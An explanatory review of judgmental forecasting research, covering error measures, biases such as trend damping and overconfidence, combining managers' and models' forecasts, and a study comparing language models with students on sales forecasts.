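# Judgmental forecasting research in the International Journal of Forecasting

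## What is judgmental forecasting, and why did forecasting researchers take it up?

A judgmental forecast is one that a person makes wholly or partly by judgment. A sales manager who looks over last year's figures and estimates sales for March is making one. So is an economist who lowers a model's growth estimate after a week of bad news, or a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70%. Researchers study how people make these forecasts, how accurate they are, and whether a person should overrule a statistical model. Much of this research has appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, a quarterly founded in 1985 and published by Elsevier for the International Institute of Forecasters.

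The line between judgmental and statistical forecasting is blurry. Wright, Lawrence and Collopy (1996) pointed out in *The role and validity of judgment in forecasting* that every forecasting method involves some judgment, since somebody has to choose the data and the model. Researchers of judgmental forecasting mostly study the judgment that goes into the forecast itself, which takes three forms.

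### Three forms of judgment

In the simplest form of judgmental forecasting, a forecaster sees the past values of a series, usually as a graph, and predicts what comes next unaided. Experimenters often invent the series so that nobody can draw on outside knowledge and they can control how much trend or noise it contains. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the whole field by many specialists, which the journal published in 2022, includes an account by Nigel Harvey of University College London of how people make these forecasts. They seem to start from the last point, then move upward if the series has been rising, or back toward the average if it has no trend but neighbouring values resemble each other. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment.

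Forecasters in companies usually start with a system forecast, a number that software produces for each stock-keeping unit (SKU), which is a distinct product line in the inventory. A planner then reviews the number and may change it. This change is called a judgmental adjustment, positive if it raises the forecast and negative if it lowers it. The number the company ends up using is the final forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) describe this process in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* as the most common way supply-chain companies forecast demand. The case for adjusting forecasts is that planners may have contextual information, which is relevant knowledge that the past data do not contain, such as a planned promotion or a competitor's launch.

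Forecasters can also state how unsure they are, either as a range ("between 550 and 650, with 90% confidence") or as the probability of an event. Onkal-Atay, Thomson and Pollock warn in their handbook chapter *Judgmental Forecasting* that a single number can suggest more precision than the forecaster has. Ranges and probabilities show users this uncertainty and let researchers check whether the forecaster was overconfident.

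### How researchers score a forecast

Suppose the system forecast for one SKU next month is 600 units. The planner hears that a retailer is keen on the product and raises the figure to 650. In the event 580 units sell. The absolute percentage error is the size of the error as a percentage of the actual value:

- system forecast: |600 − 580| / 580 = 20 / 580 = 3.45%
- final forecast: |650 − 580| / 580 = 70 / 580 = 12.07%

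The adjustment increased the forecast error by 8.62 percentage points. Practitioners use the term "forecast value added" for the change in accuracy or bias that a step in the process produces, and here the planner's step had a negative value. Had 680 units sold, the same adjustment would have cut the error from 11.76% to 4.41%. Researchers can learn almost nothing about a planner from one month, so they collect errors over many products and months.

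Researchers then summarise the absolute percentage errors by their mean (the MAPE) or their median (the MdAPE), which can be very different. If five products have errors of 3%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 174%, the MAPE is 40% and the MdAPE is 8%. Errors this large are common for products that sell slowly, because the error is divided by actual sales. A forecast of 10 for a product that sells 2 is 400% out. Percentage errors also have no upper limit when a forecast is too high, but they can't exceed 100% when it is too low, because the lowest sensible sales forecast is zero.

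A percentage error means little without something to compare it with. The usual minimum standard is the naive forecast, which uses the latest value as the prediction for the next one. If the product sold 590 units last month, the naive forecast would have missed by 1.72%, a smaller error than the software's or the planner's.

Absolute errors also don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, so researchers separately measure bias, a systematic tendency to err in one direction. A planner who is 70 units too high one month and 70 too low the next is inaccurate but unbiased over the two months. A planner who is 70 too high every month has a bias, which the company can measure and subtract from later forecasts.

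The central idea for ranges and probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Someone who gives 90% ranges for 100 products should find about 90 of the outcomes inside them. If only 60 are, the ranges were too narrow and the forecaster was overconfident. A common score for probabilities is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. In its usual form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

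Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying so (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), and a worse score of 0.20 by saying 100%.

### A new institute and a quarrel with a publisher

Armstrong and Fildes (2006), in *Making Progress in Forecasting*, recall that Spyros Makridakis invited them and Robert Carbone in 1980 to help him build up forecasting as a field of research. In 1981 the group founded the International Institute of Forecasters and held its first symposium, in Quebec, with 175 papers and 250 participants. The *Journal of Forecasting* followed in 1982, published by John Wiley. The editors and Wiley fell out over how to share the money it made, and Armstrong and Fildes admit that they predicted the outcome of their negotiating strategy poorly. In 1985 the editors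 left and started the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

The journal's founders wanted to close the gap between theory and practice, so they gave preference to papers that tested two or more reasonable methods against each other, ideally on data that had not been used to develop them. They sometimes published such papers against the advice of referees. One was a 1985 study by Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor of how accurately people extrapolate a time series, which became one of the journal's most influential papers. The policy helped research on judgment because forecasts that people drew by hand on a graph could be tested against those from any other method.

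Researchers also had a practical reason to study judgment, because research that covered only formulas would have left out most of the forecasting being done. Onkal-Atay and colleagues cite surveys going back to the 1970s in which practitioners reported using judgmental methods more than any others, and a 1990 study in which economic forecasters gave judgment more weight than their models.

### The rule against revising a forecast

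*Research on Forecasting* (Armstrong, 1986), a review of work from 1960 to 1984 published in the management journal *Interfaces*, shows most clearly how forecasting scholars regarded judgment when the *International Journal of Forecasting* began. Armstrong listed eight guidelines that he thought represented the best advice available in 1960, then checked each against the evidence since. One guideline was that forecasters should use expert opinion for several purposes, such as estimating the current state of affairs or guessing how competitors would react, but not to adjust the output of objective methods.

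Armstrong called this the most controversial of the eight. It rested on evidence from psychology, and the 1950 study he cites for it concerned predictions of who would succeed in a training programme for clinical psychologists, which is a very different task from forecasting next month's sales. Two studies of economic forecasting, from 1972 and 1975, seemed to show the opposite, with economists improving on their models' forecasts.

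Armstrong tried to reconcile them by splitting a forecast into an estimate of where things stand now and a prediction of how they will change. Official figures arrive late and get revised, so an economist who reads the news may know better than the model where the economy is today. Armstrong suggested that the experts' better estimates of current status outweighed the harm they did by adjusting the predicted change. He therefore advised forecasters to adjust only the estimate of current status, and to include any judgment about change before running the objective method. He offered this as a possible explanation, called the evidence for it limited, and said the issue remained open.

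Armstrong also concluded that expertise above a minimal level is of little value in forecasting change, and that judgment does poorly at long range. He rated bootstrapping the highest of the advances made in the 25 years. By this he meant inferring a rule from an expert's past forecasts and then using the rule instead of the expert. The rule had almost always outperformed the expert, if only slightly.

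Yet in the same review, Armstrong argued for studying judgment more. He graded each research topic by effort and payoff. Research on sophisticated extrapolation had absorbed a "very great" effort for a "low" payoff, since complicated methods had barely beaten simple ones, while research on expert opinion had a "very high" payoff and "excellent" prospects. He wanted funding moved from sophisticated extrapolation to expert opinion. He roughly estimated that the literature on judgmental forecasting had already been growing by about 14% a year for three decades.

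When Armstrong presented the eight guidelines to 26 academic forecasting experts at a conference in June 1984, they mildly agreed with most of them but not with the ban on subjective revisions. In *Metaforecasting* (1988), Makridakis urged forecasters to combine judgmental and statistical methods, arguing that each had strengths the other lacked.

### The 2006 review

*Judgmental forecasting* (Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) is the standard account of what came next. It appeared in volume 22 of the journal (pages 493–518), in the year the institute turned 25. Michael Lawrence, Paul Goodwin, Marcus O'Connor and Dilek Önkal, who wrote it, had all done experiments in the field. Lawrence and O'Connor had also written, with a third author, the 1985 study that the editors published despite the referees' resistance, and Önkal is named as Onkal-Atay on the handbook chapter. The review covers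 more than 200 studies from the preceding 25 years. Going by its keywords, its main topics are domain knowledge (another name for contextual information), prediction intervals, probability forecasts, and ways of improving judgmental forecasts.

According to the abstract of "Judgmental forecasting: A review of progress over the last 25 years", researchers had once thought of judgment as "the enemy of accuracy", but by 2006 they recognised it as "an indispensable component of forecasting". The review credits judgment with a significant and demonstrable benefit to accuracy, but also describes it as subject to many biases. It adds that much of the research had gone into managing both the benefit and the biases.

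Later papers cite the review on both the strengths and the weaknesses of judgment. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) cites it on promotions, competitors' moves, managers' knowledge and special events, all of which can affect next month's sales without showing up in last month's. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) cites it on the importance of judgment and, along with two other works, on the problems of personal and social biases, reliance on rules of thumb, and cognitive limits.

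Onkal-Atay and colleagues had already explained that the strengths and weaknesses of human judgment have the same source, which is people's openness to one-off information. A model treats a rare event as noise because its data contain too few similar events to estimate the effect, whereas a person can recognise the event's significance. Psychologists call information about such an event a broken-leg cue, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that accurately predicts a man's trips to the cinema until he breaks his leg. But the same openness also allows office politics, wishful thinking and imagined patterns to influence a planner's forecasts. Most of these don't affect a model, which treats the same data the same way every time.

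Calling this change a reversal is probably a little too simple. The 1984 survey suggests that many specialists never accepted the strict rule against revision, so by 2006 the amount of evidence had changed as well as the attitude. Armstrong and Fildes also complained in 2006 that findings on judgment had had little influence on the design of forecasting software.

### The special issues

The journal has published several special issues on judgment. Wright and colleagues (1996) introduced one and sorted the research into probability forecasts, forecasts from time series, and the interaction of judgment with statistical models, which are roughly the three forms described above. Parackal, Goodwin and O'Connor (2007) introduced another in *Judgement in forecasting*, the year after the big review. Further special issues came in 2013 and January 2017. Expert knowledge was a prominent theme in the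 2017 issue. Alvarado-Valencia, Barrero and colleagues (2017), for example, studied experts making demand forecasts.

The most recent special issue on judgment is volume 41, issue 2, of 2025. Many of its papers are cited elsewhere with earlier dates, 2023 or 2024, which can make the issue look older than it is. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes, Bolger and colleagues (2025) report 21 accepted articles. EconPapers lists 20 papers on judgment plus the introduction, so the editors may have included the introduction in their count.

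In these studies, laypeople forecast COVID-19 infections, planners adjust demand forecasts, traders bet on elections, and specialists and generalists estimate the probability of threats to humanity's survival. One paper reviews 162 earlier publications on whether algorithms reduce people's biases, and another compares human forecasters with large language models on retail sales. The focus has shifted since 2006, when studies tended to compare people with simple linear models, and several of these papers examine how people should work alongside machine learning. The editors' view has changed little, and they still call judgment a "double-edged sword".

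The editors also note that the issue has little on scenarios, the narratives about possible futures that companies use in planning. This gap is awkward because users like scenarios, yet Goodwin and colleagues found in a 2019 experiment that providing them made forecasts less accurate. The issue also has little on the use of judgment in specifying a model. Petropoulos and colleagues had found in a 2018 study that people were better than an automatic rule at avoiding the worst models but worse at picking the best. The editors wanted more on how forecasters refine their forecasts by talking to one another, and on the organisations and support systems through which forecasts reach their users.

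## What errors do people make when they forecast by judgment alone?

People who forecast a time series by eye make some errors so regularly that researchers can predict whether a forecast will be too high or too low. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with invented series, because the experimenter can use the formula that generated the series to calculate the best possible forecast and measure how far people depart from it.

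### Trend damping

The best-documented error is trend damping. People expect trends to become less steep, so they forecast too low when a series is rising and too high when it is falling. If sales have grown by 10 units a month, continuing that trend would add 80 units over the next eight months, but a typical forecaster predicts a smaller increase.

Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, gave 18 time series to 350 MBA students. The series combined three trends, three levels of randomness and two ways of drawing the graph. The students' forecasts lay below the upward trend lines and above the downward ones. The level of randomness did not significantly affect how their forecasts compared with those of a simple regression.

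In several experiments, people damped downward trends more than upward ones. O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1997) found in *Going up–going down* (*Journal of Forecasting*) that people tend to expect a falling series to turn around, and are less inclined to expect this of a rising one. This may be reasonable for sales or profits, since managers try to stop a fall but not a rise. It may also be wishful thinking, or people may have seen more rising series than falling ones.

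The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the evidence for damping itself. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, found the opposite for straight-line trends, which people damped more when they rose than when they fell. They also labelled the same kinds of series as profits for some participants and as losses for others. Forecasts were slightly higher for profits, which is consistent with both wishful thinking and an expectation that managers will act.

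### Is damping a mistake?

The traditional explanation of damping is that forecasters anchor on the last value and adjust too little for the trend. Harvey and Reimers tested this against two alternatives. The first is that damping could be an artefact of the experiments, because participants usually forecast a mixture of rising and falling series. If they pull each forecast toward the average trend they have seen, they will damp the steep trends. The second is that people may have adapted to a world in which growth slows down. An animal population or the sales of a new technology can grow exponentially at first, but eventually level off as food or customers run short.

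Gentle trends help distinguish these explanations. Under-adjustment should shrink as a trend gets flatter, but it should never turn into overshooting. People who expect a typical rate of growth, whether they learned it in the laboratory or outside, should overshoot when the trend they are shown is gentler than that. Harvey and Reimers call this overshooting anti-damping.

In one of their experiments, 299 British participants each saw 20 series with straight-line trends and forecast the next eight points of each. They took part online for a small payment, with bonuses for accuracy. One group saw a gentle set of slopes (0.6 to 3.8 pixels per period) and the other a steep set (3.0 to 6.2). The table gives the average slope of their forecasts.

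| True slope | Set | Forecast slope, low noise | Forecast slope, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | gentle | 0.89 | 1.20 |
| 3.8 | gentle | 3.34 | 3.15 |
| 3.8 | steep | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 6.2 | steep | 5.42 | 4.89 |

Participants exaggerated the gentlest trend and damped the steepest, and both errors were larger when the series was noisy. Under-adjustment can't explain the exaggeration. Participants also forecast a steeper slope for the same 3.8 line when the other lines were steep, so some of the damping comes from the mixture of series. Harvey and Reimers expect the same of sales forecasters, whose forecast for one product may depend on the trends of the products they have just dealt with.

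To test whether the mixture of series explains all of these errors, Harvey and Reimers ran another experiment in which each person saw only one series. They analysed 965 people's forecasts after removing extreme ones. People still damped straight and accelerating trends, so the mixture can't be the only cause. They also overshot a curve that was already levelling off, but this result disappeared when Harvey and Reimers put the extreme forecasts back, while the damping remained.

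The evidence favours adaptation to experience, including experience of the series in the experiment itself. But it is stronger against under-adjustment than for adaptation, because nobody has measured the "typical" growth rate separately from people's forecasts. Harvey and Reimers admit that the amount of damping is hard to predict without that measurement. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Kusev and colleagues, 2018) still describes damping as a form of under-adjustment, in which people adjust too little from the average of recent values.

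Harvey and Reimers draw further support from studies of real series. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie found that adding damping to a statistical method improved its longer-range forecasts across 1,001 real series, and a later competition with 3,003 series confirmed this. In a 1983 experiment by Keren, Israelis forecasting rising food prices damped the trend much less than Canadians did, presumably because they had lived through higher inflation. So damping, which counts as an error in the laboratory because the experimenter's formula makes the trend continue, may well improve forecasts elsewhere.

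*Betting on trends* (1993), which drew on nearly 38,000 forecasts of stock prices and exchange rates, found that non-experts expected past price trends to continue. They may also have damped those trends, expecting prices to keep moving in the same direction but more slowly. But if past price changes are of little use in predicting future ones, even a damped trend is too steep.

### Anchoring on the latest value

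Theocharis and Harvey (2015), in *Order effects in judgmental forecasting*, describe how anchoring might work when a series has a trend. The forecaster starts from the last value and adds a fraction of the difference between the last two. If the last two values are 90 and 100 and the fraction is a half, the forecast is 105. The forecaster then starts from 105 to forecast the next period. Each forecast also contains some random error, which carries over into the next one, so errors build up.

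If this is right, people should do better when they forecast the most distant period first, because they then fill in the gap between the data and that forecast instead of building one guess on another. Theocharis and Harvey tested this on 120 students at University College London, who saw 35 points of each of four types of series and forecast the next five. One group forecast the five periods in order, while the other forecast the fifth first and then the rest. Starting with the fifth takes almost no extra effort, and it made forecasts more accurate, especially for the later periods.

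People sometimes seem to anchor on the long-term average rather than the latest value. Lawrence and O'Connor (1992), in *Exploring judgemental forecasting*, found that a model with this anchor fitted people's forecasts of series with no trend. Onkal-Atay and colleagues also cite evidence of people moving too far from an anchor. Harvey and Reimers point out that a theory of anchoring that allows both too little adjustment and too much predicts nothing until it specifies when each will happen.

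### Misreading how values depend on each other

In many series, each value tends to resemble the one before. Autocorrelation measures this resemblance. It is 0 when successive values are independent and close to 1 when each stays near the last. Suppose a series has no trend, an autocorrelation of 0.5, and a latest value 8 units above its average. The best forecasts for the next three periods are 4, 2 and 1 units above the average. If the autocorrelation were 0, the best forecast for all three periods would be the average.

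Reimers and Harvey (2011), in *Sensitivity to autocorrelation in judgmental time series forecasting*, asked people to forecast from 12 series with different degrees of autocorrelation. Participants responded to the differences, but even when the values were independent, participants forecast as if a high value made another high one likely. This also happened when each person saw only one series.

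Anchoring on the latest value would also produce this error, so a single series of independent values can't distinguish between the two explanations. Reimers and Harvey prefer an explanation based on experience, as they do for damping. They suggest that people start with expectations from series they have seen before, then revise them based on the current series. Real series usually have positive autocorrelation, so assuming some of it is a sensible starting point. This explanation also accounts for people's sensitivity to the actual degree of autocorrelation, which a fixed habit of anchoring would not.

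The way a graph is drawn also affects forecasts. Theocharis, Smith and Harvey found in 2019 that people's forecasts of yearly hurricane numbers were closer to the last observation when a line joined the points. The line may make the values look more closely related than they are.

### Seeing patterns in noise

O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993), in *Judgemental forecasting in times of change*, asked people to forecast ten series that combined five kinds of abrupt change with two levels of randomness. They did significantly worse than simple statistical models around the change, even though such models take time to catch up, and also in the stable stretch after it. People kept revising their forecasts in response to random movements, especially in the noisier series.

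If a product usually sells about 100 units a month and then sells 120, demand may have risen or the month may have been a fluke. The right response depends on how often demand shifts. In a laboratory study, *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (*Management Science*, 2011), Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen found that people overreact to their forecast errors when demand is fairly stable and underreact when it is unstable. These biases reduced accuracy more in the stable conditions, where the best policy is to leave the forecast mostly unchanged.

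People also add noise to their forecasts. A sequence of best forecasts is often smooth, but people tend to draw a jagged one, possibly to make it look like the past data. *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2022) reports four online experiments with more than 4,000 participants, who added more noise when they forecast from bar charts than from separate points. They also made lower forecasts from bar charts than from points or lines.

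### Overconfidence

Forecasters give ranges that are too narrow when they underestimate how much the outcome can vary. Suppose a product's sales next month follow a bell curve centred on 600 units, with a standard deviation of 100. The correct 80% range runs from 472 to 728. A forecaster who centres the range correctly but thinks the standard deviation is 60 will give 523 to 677, and only 56% of outcomes will fall inside that range.

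Overconfidence in this sense is different from optimism. An optimist might get the width of the range right but centre it on 700, giving 572 to 828. That range contains only 60% of outcomes, so the hit rate alone makes the optimist look overconfident. The difference is in where the misses fall. The overconfident forecaster misses equally often on both sides, while nearly all of the optimist's misses are below the range. Widening the range would correct the first forecaster, but the second needs to lower it. (Optimism matters more when company planners adjust system forecasts.)

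O'Connor and Lawrence (1989), in *An examination of the accuracy of judgemental confidence intervals in time series* (*Journal of Forecasting*), tested people's ranges on 33 real series. The ranges were "excessively overconfident" at first, but they improved considerably with feedback. Calibration also depended on how difficult the series was to forecast. One reason people make their ranges too narrow may be that they respond too little to randomness. Lawrence and Makridakis's MBA students didn't widen their ranges enough for noisier series, compared with the ranges from a regression.

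Statistical ranges can also be too narrow when the formula assumes the future will vary like the past. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* covered 1,001 series and found that, for most series and methods, many more outcomes than expected fell outside the ranges. The same ranges had looked about right on the data used to fit the models.

Professionals make these errors too. In *Professional vs. amateur judgment accuracy*, Önkal and colleagues (2003) asked 40 professional currency forecasters and 57 knowledgeable amateurs to predict exchange rates one day and one week ahead. The professionals were usually more accurate, but many amateurs beat many professionals. Results depended heavily on the format and timing of the question, and apparent overconfidence could turn into underconfidence.

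*On the Trend Recognition and Forecasting Ability of Professional Traders* found a similar pattern in students and in traders at a large bank. Both groups were underconfident when they estimated the probability of a trend but overconfident when they gave ranges. The evidence that people are overconfident is therefore much stronger for ranges than for probabilities.

### Remedies

Feedback has the clearest support as a remedy for ranges that are too narrow, but it requires outcomes to arrive soon enough to learn from. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) proposes that people make a range as usual, without trying to compensate for overconfidence, and then widen it by a set factor. If someone's 50% ranges contain only 33% of outcomes, and the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges need to be about 1.6 times as wide. Forecasters need a record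 of their own past hits to find the right factor, because a factor taken from other people could widen the ranges too much.

The journal's 2025 special issue covers several other remedies. Motahhar studied how formal training improves forecasts of geopolitical events, and Fildes and colleagues' introduction presents training as a way to reduce biases in calibration. The introduction also describes a survey of over 2,000 Americans by Comerford and Soll, which suggests that forecasters should estimate levels at different dates instead of estimating a trend directly, because direct estimates can reflect political loyalties or the answer to an easier question.

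People find it very hard to extend exponential growth by eye. A quantity that doubles every week curves ever more steeply upward on an ordinary graph, but it forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka tested an extended version of the logarithmic graph and found that it improved forecasts, though some difficulties remained.

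People may damp trends, forecasting less change than the trend implies. A quantity that doubles every week rises 32-fold in five weeks and forms a straight line on a logarithmic graph. If people damped that line as much as Harvey and Reimers's participants damped their steepest low-noise line, they would forecast a rise of about 21-fold.

Overconfident individuals give probabilities that are too extreme, but the average of a group's probabilities is often too close to 50%. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, each sees a different piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 84%, but the average is still 70%.

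Pushing every average away from 50% to correct for excessive caution can make some forecasts worse. If two forecasters both start at 10% and each moves to 30% after seeing different evidence, someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 62%. Their average is 30%, and pushing it away from 50% would lower it. Peker and Wilkening developed a two-step algorithm to correct excessive caution using "meta-beliefs", which are people's beliefs about what the other forecasters believe.

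### Do these errors occur outside the laboratory?

Many of these experiments used students, and most used artificial series without context, so the results may exaggerate how badly people forecast at work. The concern about students is easier to answer than the one about artificial series. Harvey and Reimers recruited their participants on the internet, and professional traders gave ranges that were too narrow. Petropoulos, Goodwin and Fildes (2016) note that several biases are common even among people with technical knowledge of forecasting.

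The criticism that the series are artificial is more serious, and it affects some findings more than others. Trend damping and assumed dependence look like errors largely because the experimenter's series lack features that real ones usually have. Harvey and Reimers told participants in the single-series experiment that the trend was "based on real trends seen in business forecasting", which gave participants a good reason to expect it to flatten. Reacting to random movements and adding noise to a forecast seem less likely to help with real data, and O'Connor and Lawrence found overconfidence with real series.

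Onkal-Atay and colleagues report that people's poor results with abrupt changes have been attributed partly to a lack of context, since participants had only the graph, without the background information a planner might have.

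## Do experts forecast better than statistical models?

Experts have forecast better than statistical models in some studies and worse in others. They tend to do best when they know something relevant that the past data don't contain. When they see only the past data, the results are mixed.

### Forecasting from the past data alone

*An examination of the accuracy of judgmental extrapolation of time series* (Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor, 1985) is the influential paper from the journal's first issue. Onkal-Atay and colleagues list it among the studies in which judgment outperformed statistical models, so people don't always need inside knowledge to compete with them.

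Onkal-Atay and colleagues also cite four works from 1985 to 1992 that favour the models. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the series being forecast. People do relatively well when there are few data points or when they are forecasting a distant period, probably because a model then has little to estimate from. They do badly when a series is noisy and changes abruptly, and telling them about the changes only partly helps. In a 1995 experiment by Remus, O'Connor and Griggs, more accurate information about the changes improved forecasts, but people still overreacted to the latest values and didn't make full use of the information.

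The forecaster's training may matter too. In a 1998 study by Wilkie-Thomson, professional and academic currency forecasters outperformed several statistical techniques that used the same past prices. The forecasters were skilled in chartism, which means predicting prices from patterns in earlier ones, so having only past prices was less of a handicap for them than it would be for a sales planner.

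### What contextual information adds

In *The use of non-time series information in sales forecasting* (*Journal of Forecasting*), Edmundson, Lawrence and O'Connor (1988) studied how product and industry knowledge contributes to the accuracy of sales forecasts. According to Onkal-Atay and colleagues, forecasts that used contextual information were more accurate than both judgmental forecasts made without it and statistical forecasts.

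Sanders and Ritzman (1992) also found that contextual knowledge made judgmental forecasts more accurate, in *The need for contextual and technical knowledge in judgmental forecasting* (*Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*). Their 1995 paper, *Bringing judgment into combination forecasts*, defines contextual knowledge as what people learn on the job about the particular products and series they forecast, and technical knowledge as what they learn from courses on forecasting models and data analysis. The distinction matters for hiring and training because someone can have one kind of knowledge without the other.

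Studies have also repeatedly found that financial analysts, who follow companies' news as well as past figures, forecast more accurately than models. But Onkal-Atay and colleagues warn that few studies have controlled for contextual information, so its effect is hard to separate from other differences between the forecasters.

The M2-Competition is the main evidence on the other side. Spyros Makridakis's earlier M-Competition compared forecasting methods on 1,001 time series. Critics objected that real forecasters can use information the contestants did not have, such as news of a machine breakdown, a strike at a competitor or a steep price rise. Makridakis, Chatfield and colleagues designed the M2-Competition to meet this objection (*The M2-competition*, 1993).

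Five forecasters received 29 real series, 23 from four companies and six macroeconomic. The data ran through September, and they forecast each of the next 15 months. They could combine statistical methods with their own judgment and ask the companies for any information they wanted. A year later they received the new figures and forecast another 15 months. Even so, their accuracy differed little, if at all, from that in the earlier competition.

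This result is hard to reconcile with the studies that favour contextual information, but differences between them may explain it. The M2 forecasters were outsiders who had to think of the right questions, whereas a company's own planner may hear about a promotion without asking. Much contextual information is also short-lived. News of a promotion in November could improve the forecast for only one or two of the 15 months. With only five forecasters and 29 series, the contest could also easily have missed a modest benefit.

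The value of contextual information probably also depends on how much a series varies. Sanders and Ritzman's 1995 results suggest giving heavy weight to forecasts based on contextual knowledge when a series has moderate to high variability. A formula already captures most of what anyone could predict about steady sales, but when sales change a lot from month to month, some of the changes may have causes that a person in the company knows about.

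### Half model, half manager

In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (*Management Science*), Blattberg and Hoch (1990) studied five business forecasting situations and found that combining a model's forecast with a manager's was more accurate than using either alone in all five. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. The combination raised R² by an average of 0.09, or 16%, over the better single forecast, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They also proposed a simple rule of averaging the two forecasts with equal weights.

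Averaging works because errors partly cancel. Suppose a product sells 600 units, the model forecast 540 and the manager forecast 680. Their errors are 60 and 80 units, but the average forecast, 610, is off by only 10. If the model had forecast 640 instead, both forecasts would have been too high, and their average, 660, would have been more accurate than the manager's forecast but less accurate than the model's.

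Over many forecasts, the benefit depends on how often the errors fall on opposite sides. Let the model's error be e₁ and the manager's error e₂. Assume that both forecasts are unbiased, that both errors have variance s², and that the correlation between them is r. The error of the average is (e₁ + e₂)/2, so its variance is:

(s² + s² + 2rs²) / 4 = s²(1 + r) / 2

If the standard deviation of each error is 100 units, s² is 10,000. With a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average's error is 10,000 × 1.4 / 2 = 7,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 84 units. With no correlation it would be about 71 units. With a correlation of 1 it would still be 100, because the manager and the model would always make the same mistake. A manager who looks at the model's forecast first may make similar errors and so add very little to the average, even if the manager's forecast is accurate.

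The rule can fail when one forecast is much worse than the other. Suppose the model's errors still have a standard deviation of 100 units and a correlation of 0.4 with the manager's, but the manager's have a standard deviation of 150. The average's errors then have a standard deviation of about 105, so the company would do better to use the model alone. Giving the model 80% of the weight would be slightly better still, with a standard deviation of about 96. With this correlation, equal weights beat the better forecaster only if the other's standard deviation is less than about 1.4 times as large.

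Bias can also make the average less accurate than the model alone. If the manager and the model have equal variances but the manager's forecasts are 120 units too high on average, the combined forecast will be 60 units too high on average. Its mean squared error, the variance plus the squared bias, is then 7,000 + 3,600 = 10,600, compared with 10,000 for the unbiased model. Correcting the manager's bias before averaging would reduce the combined forecast's error to 7,000.

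A company could estimate the best weights from past forecasts instead of using 50:50. But it may have only a few months of comparable records, and weights estimated from so little data can be badly wrong. Onkal-Atay and colleagues report that some studies favour weights from a regression and others a simple average. Clemen (1989) reviewed the literature for the journal in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that combining can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones.

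Combining forecasts can improve accuracy even when the forecasters have no contextual information. In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* (1986), Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor had two groups in a laboratory make judgmental forecasts for the 68 monthly series of the M-Competition. They averaged these forecasts either with each other or with those from exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives more weight to recent values, and the averages were more accurate than single forecasts. But the advantage of combining seems most reliable when the experts have information that the model doesn't use, and if the model is poor, the combination can be less accurate than judgment alone.

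The same algebra applies to a crowd. If n forecasters each have error variance s² and the errors of every pair have correlation r, the variance of their average error is s²(r + (1 − r)/n). With a standard deviation of 100 units and a correlation of 0.4, the average of ten people has a standard deviation of about 68 units, and the average of a thousand has one of about 63. The last 990 people add little because averaging can't remove errors that everyone shares. Ten better forecasters, with individual standard deviations of 90 units and the same correlation, would have an average with a standard deviation of about 61 units, lower than that of the thousand.

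### Forecasting events

Several papers in the 2025 special issue concern the probabilities of events, which often have no long data series to fit a model to. Atanasov and colleagues compared ways of collecting and combining forecasts from crowds and found that small, elite crowds outperformed larger ones, as Fildes and colleagues report in their introduction. Karger and colleagues asked specialists and generalists about threats to humanity's survival, and the specialists were more pessimistic, particularly about the long-run risk from AI. Nobody can score the long-run forecasts yet, so we can't yet tell from this disagreement which group is better calibrated. Researchers can, however, check whether a person's probabilities are coherent before the outcome is known. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance of happening and an 80% chance of not happening has made a mistake, because the two should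 add up to 100%. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein proposed a measure of coherence for identifying superior forecasters, though coherent probabilities can still be wrong.

### Language models as forecasters

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have complicated the comparison between people and models. They can process text about a promotion along with past sales data, so contextual information is no longer available only to people.

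In *Human vs Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023) compared five language models with 123 people in August 2023. The participants were business graduate students at an Australian university with an average of a year and a half of business experience, though the paper describes them as experts. All had completed a course in time series forecasting, and they earned between 5 and 20 Australian dollars depending on their accuracy.

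Each participant forecast the next period's sales for 24 products of an Australian food manufacturer, based on sales in 24 past periods. They also saw a system forecast, whether there would be a promotion, and whether competitors' activity would raise or lower sales by up to 10%. The language models received the same information, with the past sales in a table instead of a graph. The researchers had expected the language models to outperform people because the models would be free of human psychological biases.

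The table shows how much larger each model's average absolute percentage error was than the students', after adjusting for the level of actual sales.

| Language model | Extra error, percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 0.7 | no |
| Bing | 2.7 | no |
| Bard | 4.9 | no |
| Llama 2 | 9.2 | yes |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 14.8 | yes |

None of the five language models beat the students, and the best roughly matched them. But the estimates are imprecise, because each model made at most one forecast per product. The 95% range for ChatGPT-4 runs from about 4.5 points better than the students to about 5.9 points worse. The models were also compared with individual students, and the average of all 123 forecasts would probably have been harder to beat, for the reasons given above.

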